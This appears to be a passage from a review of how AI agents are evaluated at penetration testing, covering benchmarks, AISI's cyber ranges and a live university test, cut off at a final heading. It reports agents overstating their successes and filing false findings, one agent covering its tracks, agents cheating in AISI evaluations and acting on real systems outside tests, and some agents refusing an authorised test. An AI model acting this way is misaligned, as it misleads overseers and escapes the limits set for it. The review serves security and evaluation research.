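Contamination affects most of these benchmarks because researchers usually build them from published flaws. Of the 30 flaws in the 300-server test, 28 have catalogue numbers from 2024 or earlier, and public exploits for many of them have existed for years. This is a serious problem if someone uses the score to predict how an agent would do against unfamiliar software, but it matters less for a test of known flaws, because a criminal's model will have been trained on the same exploits.

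Yang and colleagues included one system with a zero-day that had no public description, and no model identified it, but a single flaw is limited evidence. Researchers can seldom catch a model using a memorised answer as clearly as OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, so it is safer to use new targets or ones without published solutions, as Bouchari and colleagues did.

Hints can change a score even more. GPT-4's score fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given descriptions of the flaws. Luo and colleagues complain that some benchmarks reveal much more than that. They say AutoPenBench often gives the name and version of the vulnerable service, and CVE-Bench sometimes tells the agent where to send an attack and in what format. The score then measures only the parts of the attack that the hints don't cover.

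The effect of outside information also depends on how well it fits the task. Sample exploits helped every agent that Yu and colleagues tested, but Peng and colleagues found that external knowledge bases did not help in most cases. This is probably because Yu and colleagues had checked their samples and written them for known flaws of the kind in the test, whereas an agent searching a general collection may retrieve something that does not apply.

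### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Scoring partial progress shows how far a failed agent got, as in the trials by Lovelace and colleagues, but a score of 50% can be misread as half a break-in when the owner has lost nothing. Checklists also assume that the experts thought of every route. Yang and colleagues defend their checklist by saying that no model came up with a strategy the experts had missed, but that may not hold for later models.

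Researchers also report repeated attempts in different ways. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. Attempts on the same target are not independent, so the gap between the two rates is usually smaller. The simplest GPT-5 agent that Bouchari and colleagues tested succeeded in 45 of 90 runs, solving 19 of the 30 challenges at least once and 12 of them every time. Its success rate is therefore 50%, 63% or 40%, depending on which measure researchers report.

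Scoring an agent by the best of several attempts makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying. But a company that buys an agent to test its own systems needs one that works every time, because if three runs produce contradictory reports, the company won't know which to believe.

### When an agent is wrong about its own success

Scoring an agent by asking it whether it succeeded is simple but unreliable. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) describes 360 runs in which the systems claimed 132 successes, but people who checked the records confirmed only 69. The best combination, PentestAgent running on GPT-5.1, solved half of the tasks at least once in three attempts. A system of the same name scored 3% in PentestEval with GPT-4o, though on different targets and without counting the best of several attempts. Of the 291 failed runs in *From Assistant to Agent*, 114 broke down while the agent was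 verifying the attack surface, the parts of the target that an attacker can reach.

Luo and colleagues instead checked for a working connection to a shell on the target. This check protects the score from false positives, but it doesn't help an agent on a real system, where the agent has to judge the evidence itself and false positives waste someone's time.

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents judge evidence by making some of it false. The researchers placed a program between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable online shop. The program passed the agent's requests to the shop unchanged, but in half of the 450 runs it altered certain replies, which left the shop just as vulnerable. The study tested five models in the same harness and matched every run with altered replies to one with unaltered replies.

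Chen and colleagues counted a finding as verified only if the agent obtained real proof, reported the flaw, and had a record that supported the report. Two AI judges assessed each report without knowing which model wrote it or whether the replies were honest, and a human expert checked all 450 final assessments.

| Flaw | False reply | Verified with honest replies | Verified with false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
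| SQL injection | A successful attack looks like a failed login or an empty search, every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Secret data in a login token | The data is missing from the first token | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The basket looks like the attacker's own, the first two times | 45.3% | 40.0% |

In the SQL injection runs, the false replies made the agents take more actions, which could be mistaken for progress. The median run had 14 more actions than the matching run with true replies, and nine of those were repetitions. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a different approach or cross-checked the result, but none of those 19 runs recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help.

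Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between the flaws to the type of evidence, such as a direct proof or something the agent can obtain again. How often the program disguised the evidence explains them at least as well. It disguised every SQL injection it recognised, but only the first token and the first two looks at the basket, so an agent that tried either of those again later could discover the truth. The 0% for SQL injection is therefore close to a worst case and does not show that this flaw is especially confusing.

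The experiment also tested only one kind of error, in which real flaws appear to be absent. The inflated claims in *From Assistant to Agent* came from the opposite error, in which agents saw successes where there were none. In both cases, the agent accepted a plausible reply without confirming it another way. Defenders could exploit this by using false replies to waste an intruder's time. For an owner who relies on an agent's report, however, a failure to find flaws is weak evidence of safety. Even with accurate replies, the agents failed to verify more than half of the SQL injection and basket flaws.

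### Do specialised designs beat a general coding agent?

Bouchari and colleagues used their 30 web challenges to compare hand-built designs with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent. The challenges' developers have not released official solutions, so Bouchari and colleagues solved all 30 themselves to see where the agents went wrong.

In the simplest design, one agent, the executor, did everything. A second design added an evaluator, which could reject an action before the executor carried it out. A third added a planner, which explored the target, identified the likely flaw and wrote a plan for the other two agents. All three designs used GPT-5, while Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.5.

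| Design | Successful runs | Challenges solved every time | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 45 of 90 | 12 of 30 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| Executor and evaluator | 50 of 90 | 14 of 30 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 53 of 90 | 16 of 30 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | only one run each | $1.26 | 285 seconds |

Every design solved 19 challenges, which Bouchari and colleagues call a tie. Calling it a tie favours the specialised designs, because they had three attempts at each challenge while Claude Code had one. In a single pass, the best specialised design would have solved between 17 and 18 on average. But Claude Code also ran on a different model, so the comparison cannot show which harness is better. The three GPT-5 designs are easier to compare because they share a model. With the additional parts, the agent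 was cheaper and somewhat more consistent, but it took almost three times as long and solved no additional challenges.

The logs show that the savings arose because an agent with a plan was less likely to get sidetracked and gave up earlier when the plan was wrong. In one run, the lone executor confirmed a flaw at its ninth step, then made six irrelevant probes before returning to exploit it. In another, it found a way past a filter, then spent its remaining steps searching the website's image files for the flag.

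The planner named the right flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the other agents exploited 19 of those. Recognising the flaw was therefore a larger obstacle than exploiting it, as Probst and colleagues also found on Linux. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. Three challenges required a web browser, which none of the agents had, and one required several actions at once, which the specialised designs could not perform. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the shared limit of 19 reflects fundamental limitations in how models reason about security, but a fairer test of that idea would include a browser.

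Peng and colleagues' larger comparison supports a similar answer. Single agents matched, and sometimes beat, complicated teams of agents on most easy and medium tasks, but on hard tasks they used more tokens per request than most teams. A specialised design can still be worth using if it costs less, is more consistent or keeps better records. But anyone who wants to show that it can break into more targets now has to beat an ordinary coding agent with the same model and number of attempts.

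### What the literature reviews add

Reviews of the field differ mainly because they cover different things. In *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing*, Curtis and Eisty (2025) examined 58 peer-reviewed studies and judged the field to be at an early stage. But 77% of the studies were about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, so that judgment is weak evidence about agents built on language models. A review by He et al. concentrated on language models and found 81 papers from 2023 to 2026. Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni surveyed the period from late 2022 to early 2026 and treated reliability, safety and evaluation as open questions.

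Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports for the trade publication Help Net Security on the latest review, which is also the most relevant to the stages of an attack. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents can often handle the separate stages but lose track of information between them, including credentials, login sessions, network routes and permissions. An agent may try a password on the wrong machine, or plan its next move around a connection that has since closed. The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to an outdated picture of the network, although a research system called Incalmo did far better than its rivals.

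In two runs reported in *APT-Agent*, the agent opened a remote session on the target and then failed to connect to it. A benchmark that scored exploitation separately might have counted both runs as successes, since the exploit had worked. Tests that supply the correct result of each previous stage are particularly likely to miss this kind of failure, because the agent doesn't have to use its own results from one stage in the next.

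The reviewers recommend that the model that carries out an action should not also decide whether it succeeded. They also recommend that agents record where each password came from and which targets it may be used on, and undo their changes after a test. There is much less evidence on persistence, which means keeping access to a system after the break-in, since only five of the 111 studies examined it.

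Many of the reviewed results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. Yang and colleagues obtained PentestEval's 31%, which the reviewers cite, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The 300-server test appeared in June 2026, but its newest models date from December 2025. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, sometimes took over Happe and Cito's entire Windows network, which requires an agent to carry stolen login data from one server to the next. The reviews are therefore a better guide to what went wrong with the agents of 2024 and 2025 than to how often the best current ones make the same mistakes.

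## Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that tests whether an agent can carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. The network is usually divided into parts that cannot all reach one another, and the agent has to work its way from the edge to a target deep inside. An agent that passes a separate test of every stage can still fail on a network, because what it does on the second machine depends on what it obtained from the first.

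A long attack also gives an agent more chances to fail than one with six stages. An agent that passes each of 32 steps 90% of the time and cannot retry will complete only about 3% of its attacks. Finishing therefore depends heavily on recovering from errors, for example by abandoning a server that provides no further access or logging in again after a connection drops.

### Incalmo and its 40 networks

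*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the California reviewers singled out for its success at lateral movement. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, first set up 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. They modelled one on the 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In that break-in, the attackers got in through a known flaw in a web server, found stored passwords and used them to take data from 48 databases. The agent had to copy out important files on ten of the networks and gain administrator rights on key machines in the other 30. The networks had only publicly known flaws and no defenders.

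The researchers tried existing systems on ten of these networks. A plain agent with a shell, running on Claude Sonnet 4, performed best. The researchers had written its instructions with an expert from an AI company. It succeeded on only two of the ten networks, and got just some of the data on those. PentestGPT never issued more than six commands before stopping, and it often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own computer.

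Between 47% and 90% of the shell agent's actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. The agent also filled its context window with raw output. In one run of 108 commands, the output of a single command, mostly file names, took up about a fifth of the history.

With Incalmo, the model can't use a shell and can request only five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. Ordinary programs carry out each task, using existing exploits where needed. Other programs keep a database of everything the attack has discovered, work out possible routes through the network, and maintain control of the machines already taken. The model therefore doesn't have to get a command's syntax right, and it can query the database instead of remembering details such as passwords.

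On the copy of the Equifax network, for example, the model ordered an attack on one web server but got no further that way. It then tried the other server, found login details there and went on to the databases.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and the shell agent with the same model succeeded on 3. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one important file or machine in at least one of five runs. That rule is generous, but Incalmo also succeeded in all five runs on 28 of the networks. Across all five runs combined, however, it reached every target on only 9 networks and at least half of the targets on 21. Sometimes the model stopped after reaching one target. That may be enough for an attacker who wants one database, but an owner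 who used the system to look for every way in would miss a lot.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the shell agent, which had to write its own commands while Incalmo already had working exploits. But the exploits do not explain the whole difference. When Singer and colleagues replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, including the use of particular exploits, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any of ten networks. In another test, they kept the five tasks but had language-model agents carry them out, and the system failed on all three networks. It could still succeed when a language model took over only some of the tasks, such as moving between machines. The models of the time could plan an attack in broad terms, but they could not also reliably handle all of the details.

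On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the attacker had to scan from outside and then again from a machine inside. The model did not seem to account for the possibility that the second scan could give a different result, and more stored exploits would not have fixed this.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's design mattered more than the size of the model. Each of the ten models, some of them small and cheap, succeeded on six to nine of the ten test networks when Incalmo carried out the plans. The tests did not include OpenAI's reasoning models, because the company's safeguards blocked them from attacking. Within about a year, however, much better models were completing long attacks without a system like Incalmo.

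The evidence for this comes from AISI's cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. The agent is a simple loop with a standard set of attack tools, much like the shell agent that failed on most of Singer and colleagues' networks.

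The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power station. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models have done worse on it than on the first range.

The table combines results from two AISI reports, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with Epoch AI's count of failures on Cooling Tower.

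| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in results AISI published in April 2026. It finished an average of 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos average includes three complete runs of 32 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Its advantage therefore came mostly from the three complete runs.

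With ten runs per model, the rise from three completed runs to six could be chance. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no other model had done. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, and AISI points out that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. A test result therefore applies to the particular version tested, which caused some confusion in the public debate about this model.

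The first version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers that an attacker has to pass through before reaching the industrial equipment. The test therefore didn't show how well this version could attack that equipment.

Both ranges were also easy targets because the attacker already had access to the network and faced no defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

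### What 100 million tokens buy

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per run. Most of these tokens are repeated text, because the harness sends the model the history again at every step. In the most expensive Incalmo run, 99% of the 5.8 million tokens were input and the rest were output. If a history is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 100 million allows about 1,000 actions. The harness for The Last Ones also condensed the history from time to time, so a run could continue after it had outgrown the context window.

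A large token budget gives an agent time to fail and try something else, but this helps little if the agent keeps making the same mistake. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes from AISI's results that older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early in The Last Ones. Mythos Preview and a version of GPT-5.5 made most of their gains after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. A test with a small budget can therefore hide most of the difference between an old model and a new one.

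An attacker can also spend the money on more runs. If a model completes an attack in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds about 83% of the time. A model that fails in most runs may therefore be quite dependable for an attacker who can afford several.

The 83% chance of at least one success in five runs is uncertain because it is based on only ten AISI runs, three of which succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five runs between roughly 30% and more than 99%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but on a real network the first four attempts might alert the owner or lock the accounts that the fifth needs.

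### How fast the ability is growing

Two ranges are too few to plot a trend, so AISI measures progress on a larger set of shorter tasks. For each model, it estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

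In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, which multiplies them by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time, measured from late 2024, to 4.7 months, which multiplies them by almost 6 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend.

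Other groups have found similar rates. Results on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study of attack skills by Lyptus Research, a firm that worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but this was at 50% reliability, so it can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but all three groups measure time horizons, so any weakness in that method would affect all of their estimates.

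One such weakness is that AISI has few tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. Only six tasks in its set take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Because the models no longer fail these tasks, AISI can say that their time horizons are long but not how long. The trend among earlier models is more certain, since leaving out any single model only moves the estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0.

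AISI also limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on its ranges, to keep old and new models comparable. Without a limit, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It has since reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to agents doing short tasks with few tokens, and it doesn't translate directly into steps completed on a network.

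### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and at first gave it only to selected partners so they could secure important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for both positions.

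Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index, including the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model develops exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI calls the jump unambiguous. The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less clear, because the two intervals overlap, and much of the improvement came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic benchmark.

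The sceptics had a point too, since some of them were comparing GPT-5.5 with an internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to it in ability. That version, which produced some of the early test results, was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's results fit this explanation. The first version it tested completed The Last Ones exactly as often as GPT-5.5 did, and only the newer one completed it more often.

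The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Just after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record among 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly.

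Epoch AI concludes that the claims about Mythos Preview were more than hype. It considers the improvement in exploit development large, but suspects that discovery improved mainly through fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws were serious. That seems right, although the question is less pressing now that newer models have overtaken Mythos Preview. In Irregular's multi-step scenarios, Mythos Preview averaged 29%, against 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

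### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones put a route through the network for the attacker to find, so success there was little evidence that an agent could break into a network someone had tried to secure. AISI built a harder range to answer this objection and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it in detail. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separate Active Directory systems, one each for the company's general business, its administrators and its researchers. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, the network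 signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines.

The agent started on a Linux machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to gain control of the Windows computers in the research department, and it proved this by retrieving the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. It received only the goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this as a test of whether a model could "discover and exploit an attack path" in a network designed not to have one.

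| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity when announcing the model in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did the same job in about a third of the time at less than half the cost.

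A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty, so twelve out of twelve does not show that the model never fails. But even 78% would be a great improvement on the best result from the spring, which was six out of ten on The Last Ones, a far easier network. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

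The five hours in that headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run took almost three times as long, but the extra time probably gives network owners little protection, since an intruder could start on a Friday evening and finish by Saturday morning.

Zorz also reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. In Incalmo, by contrast, the model chose from five tasks and ordinary software looked up an exploit. An old complaint about agents is that they fix on one idea and cannot drop it. An agent with that weakness should have got stuck during a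 run of 15 or 40 hours, but neither model got stuck for good in 23 completed runs.

### What made the test easier

One limit of this result, which AISI describes in its technical report, is that a router in the range was set up incorrectly. The error let the models reach protected internal systems directly from their starting machine, when they should have had to take over one of the company's outward-facing computers first. The results therefore show what the models can do once they have a foothold inside the network, but not how often they would have gained that foothold on their own.

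The mistake alone was not enough to compromise the whole network, though. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and failed every time. Real networks also have plenty of badly configured routers, and a real attacker would use them. The mistake matters only because AISI tested one fewer layer of defence than it intended.

Agents are good at finding such gaps in a test. In July 2026, AISI reported that agents had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In some evaluations that year, agents acted on real systems outside the test. AISI then tightened the security of its testing.

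OpenAI's safeguards were switched off for the Zero Energy runs, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released models, which may refuse such a task or draw attention to the user. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on this range, so it is not known whether Anthropic's latest model would do as well.

The simulated network also had no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on them to manage users and protect data. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it did not work well on simulated machines. That seems a significant gap, since the goal was to retrieve an administrator's password data. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 or later.

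Some differences from a real company made Zero Energy harder to attack. It had no employees for an intruder to trick, and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a large organisation. Many real networks are also less carefully designed than Zero Energy's, which the NCSC helped to review. Some real companies may therefore be easier to break into than Zero Energy, and others harder.

AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve it. The budget is the easiest of these to change. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens at roughly $2.30 per million, or about $170, so doubling the budget would cost a criminal group very little. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. Its argument is convincing about the attacker's side, but it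 does not show that 12 out of 12 is a lower bound on success against real companies, because the defence was weaker than it could have been. Most importantly, nobody was there to respond to the attack.

Zero Energy's security software could detect and block some things automatically, but no person or AI system looked at the alerts and decided what to do. An exercise with human attackers suggests how much this matters. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency broke into two organisations. The water facility quickly detected the intruders and cut them off. The government organisation also received security alerts but failed to act on them.

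Zero Energy resembles the second organisation. A model that needs 15 hours gives a defender like the water facility a lot of time to notice it, and its experiments along the way may well set off alarms. It is uncertain whether the model could stay hidden. Avoiding attention might force an agent to work more slowly or give up its best route, and Irregular's separate tests found that Astra was hardly better at evasion than Sol.

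*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has already responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI had said in the spring, before the results, that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. Zero Energy has the stronger controls, but nobody monitors them yet.

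## Authorised tests on live systems

AISI knew what an agent had to retrieve from Zero Energy, and it could rebuild the network after every run. An organisation that tests its own working systems has neither advantage. As He and colleagues point out, the agent in a typical puzzle knows which machine to attack and that the machine has a flaw, whereas a real tester has to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones. Nobody has a full list of the flaws on a real network, and its users need it to keep running during the test.

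### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of agents and people on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, mostly running Unix-type systems. Ten professionals each agreed to work at least ten hours for a flat fee of $2,000. They and the agents had the same kind of attack machine and an account with student permissions.

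The researchers ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, their own harness. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to any number of sub-agents, and at one point eight were running at once. A separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it, partly by trying to reproduce the flaw. When the supervisor signals that it has finished, the harness summarises the work, clears the history and starts a new session, so a run can last many hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as supervisor, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

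Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. It also earned points for complexity, based on ratings from 1 to 10 of how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). A tester who exploited the flaw got D + E complexity points, while one who only confirmed that the conditions for it were present got D − 0.2E. A critical flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 was therefore worth 18 points if the tester exploited it and 8.4 if the tester only confirmed it. Oddly, an unexploited flaw earned fewer points the harder it was to exploit.

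| Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second human | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third human | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
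| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It led the next human by only 5.2 points, less than one more critical flaw was worth. It also came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its high ranking doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the two.

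The penalty for unexploited flaws mattered more. The third human reported 13 valid flaws but exploited only a few. If everyone had received full credit for unexploited flaws, that person would have come first with 153 points and ARTEMIS third with 112. The agents were told to exploit what they found, while the humans were told to work as they would for a client. The formula also did not deduct points for false reports, which helped the agents.

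Three of the existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance, despite its success on its designers' simulated networks. Among the agents that used GPT-5, the harness made a large difference. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4, although the two were almost level on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, at 48.6% and 45.9%. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage may simply come from running for longer. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes with almost three quarters of the points that ARTEMIS earned in ten hours with the same model.

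Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the models' knowledge of security. That may be right, but only one version rotated its supervisor, and each ran only once.

### False reports and missed flaws

The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were false and one was a duplicate, even though ARTEMIS had a module for catching such mistakes. In one case, it reported a successful login because the web server had returned its standard "OK" code. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately. Agents made the same kind of mistake in benchmarks, where it only affected a score, but in this test someone at the university had to investigate.

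ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows computer through a web page meant for remote administration. ARTEMIS found the page but reported only minor faults in its settings. Working through text helped it elsewhere. Modern browsers would not load the management page of one old server, so the humans gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

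The researchers then retested the GPT-5 version on four flaws that humans had found and it had missed. It had five attempts at each flaw, of up to two hours each, with hints ranging from a detailed one to only the machine's name. It found every flaw at least once but succeeded in only 8 of the 20 attempts. Lin and colleagues conclude that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising the flaws. This agrees with the Linux and web experiments. Chance clearly played a part too, since ARTEMIS found the remote-administration flaw when given only the machine's name but missed it with the most detailed hint.

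People and agents also followed up their discoveries differently. One professional noted a promising directory server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could send a sub-agent to investigate straight away. But the best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually submitted its finding and moved on, sometimes missing a more serious flaw on the same machine.

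### What an hour of testing costs

Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. Only the GPT-5 version cost $18, and it came seventh of the 15 people and agents that reported anything. The version that came second, ahead of nine professionals, cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding and found two critical flaws, while the second-placed version cost about $66 per valid finding and found five.

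The $60 is the average American penetration tester's salary, about $125,000, divided by the hours in a working year. A client who hires a security firm also pays for the firm's overheads and profit, and the participants in this study earned up to $200 an hour. The agents' figures cover only the fees for using the models, not supervision. A researcher watched every agent session, ready to stop it, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. A system owner who wanted the same supervision would pay for at least one person's time, and probably for someone to check the reports.

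Model costs have changed a lot since then. A typical run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable than any model in the ARTEMIS study. The people who work with the agent may soon be a system owner's main expense, if they aren't already.

### How fair the comparison was

Lin and colleagues recruited the professionals through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations, and selected them based on self-reported experience. Most held recognised certificates, and several had found critical flaws in widely used software. But ten volunteers are not a representative sample of the profession, and the flat fee gave them no financial reason to do more than the minimum. The winner also had a head start because they had studied the university's public systems before receiving the attack machine.

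Most penetration tests last one or two weeks. A ten-hour limit probably suits an agent that can investigate several machines at once, and it gives people less time to learn how the network is structured. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They do not report how much the last six would have added, which would have hinted at how the agent might do in a longer test.

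The university's defences were also weaker than usual, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. This helped both the agents and the human testers, so it is hard to know which would have done worse against a normal response.

The study covers one network and one run of each agent, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for meaningful statistical tests. The results therefore only weakly support any exact ranking. They are still good evidence that an agent built on 2025 models could find serious flaws in a large, working network and compete with competent professionals for a day, and they probably understate what the best current models could do.

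### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

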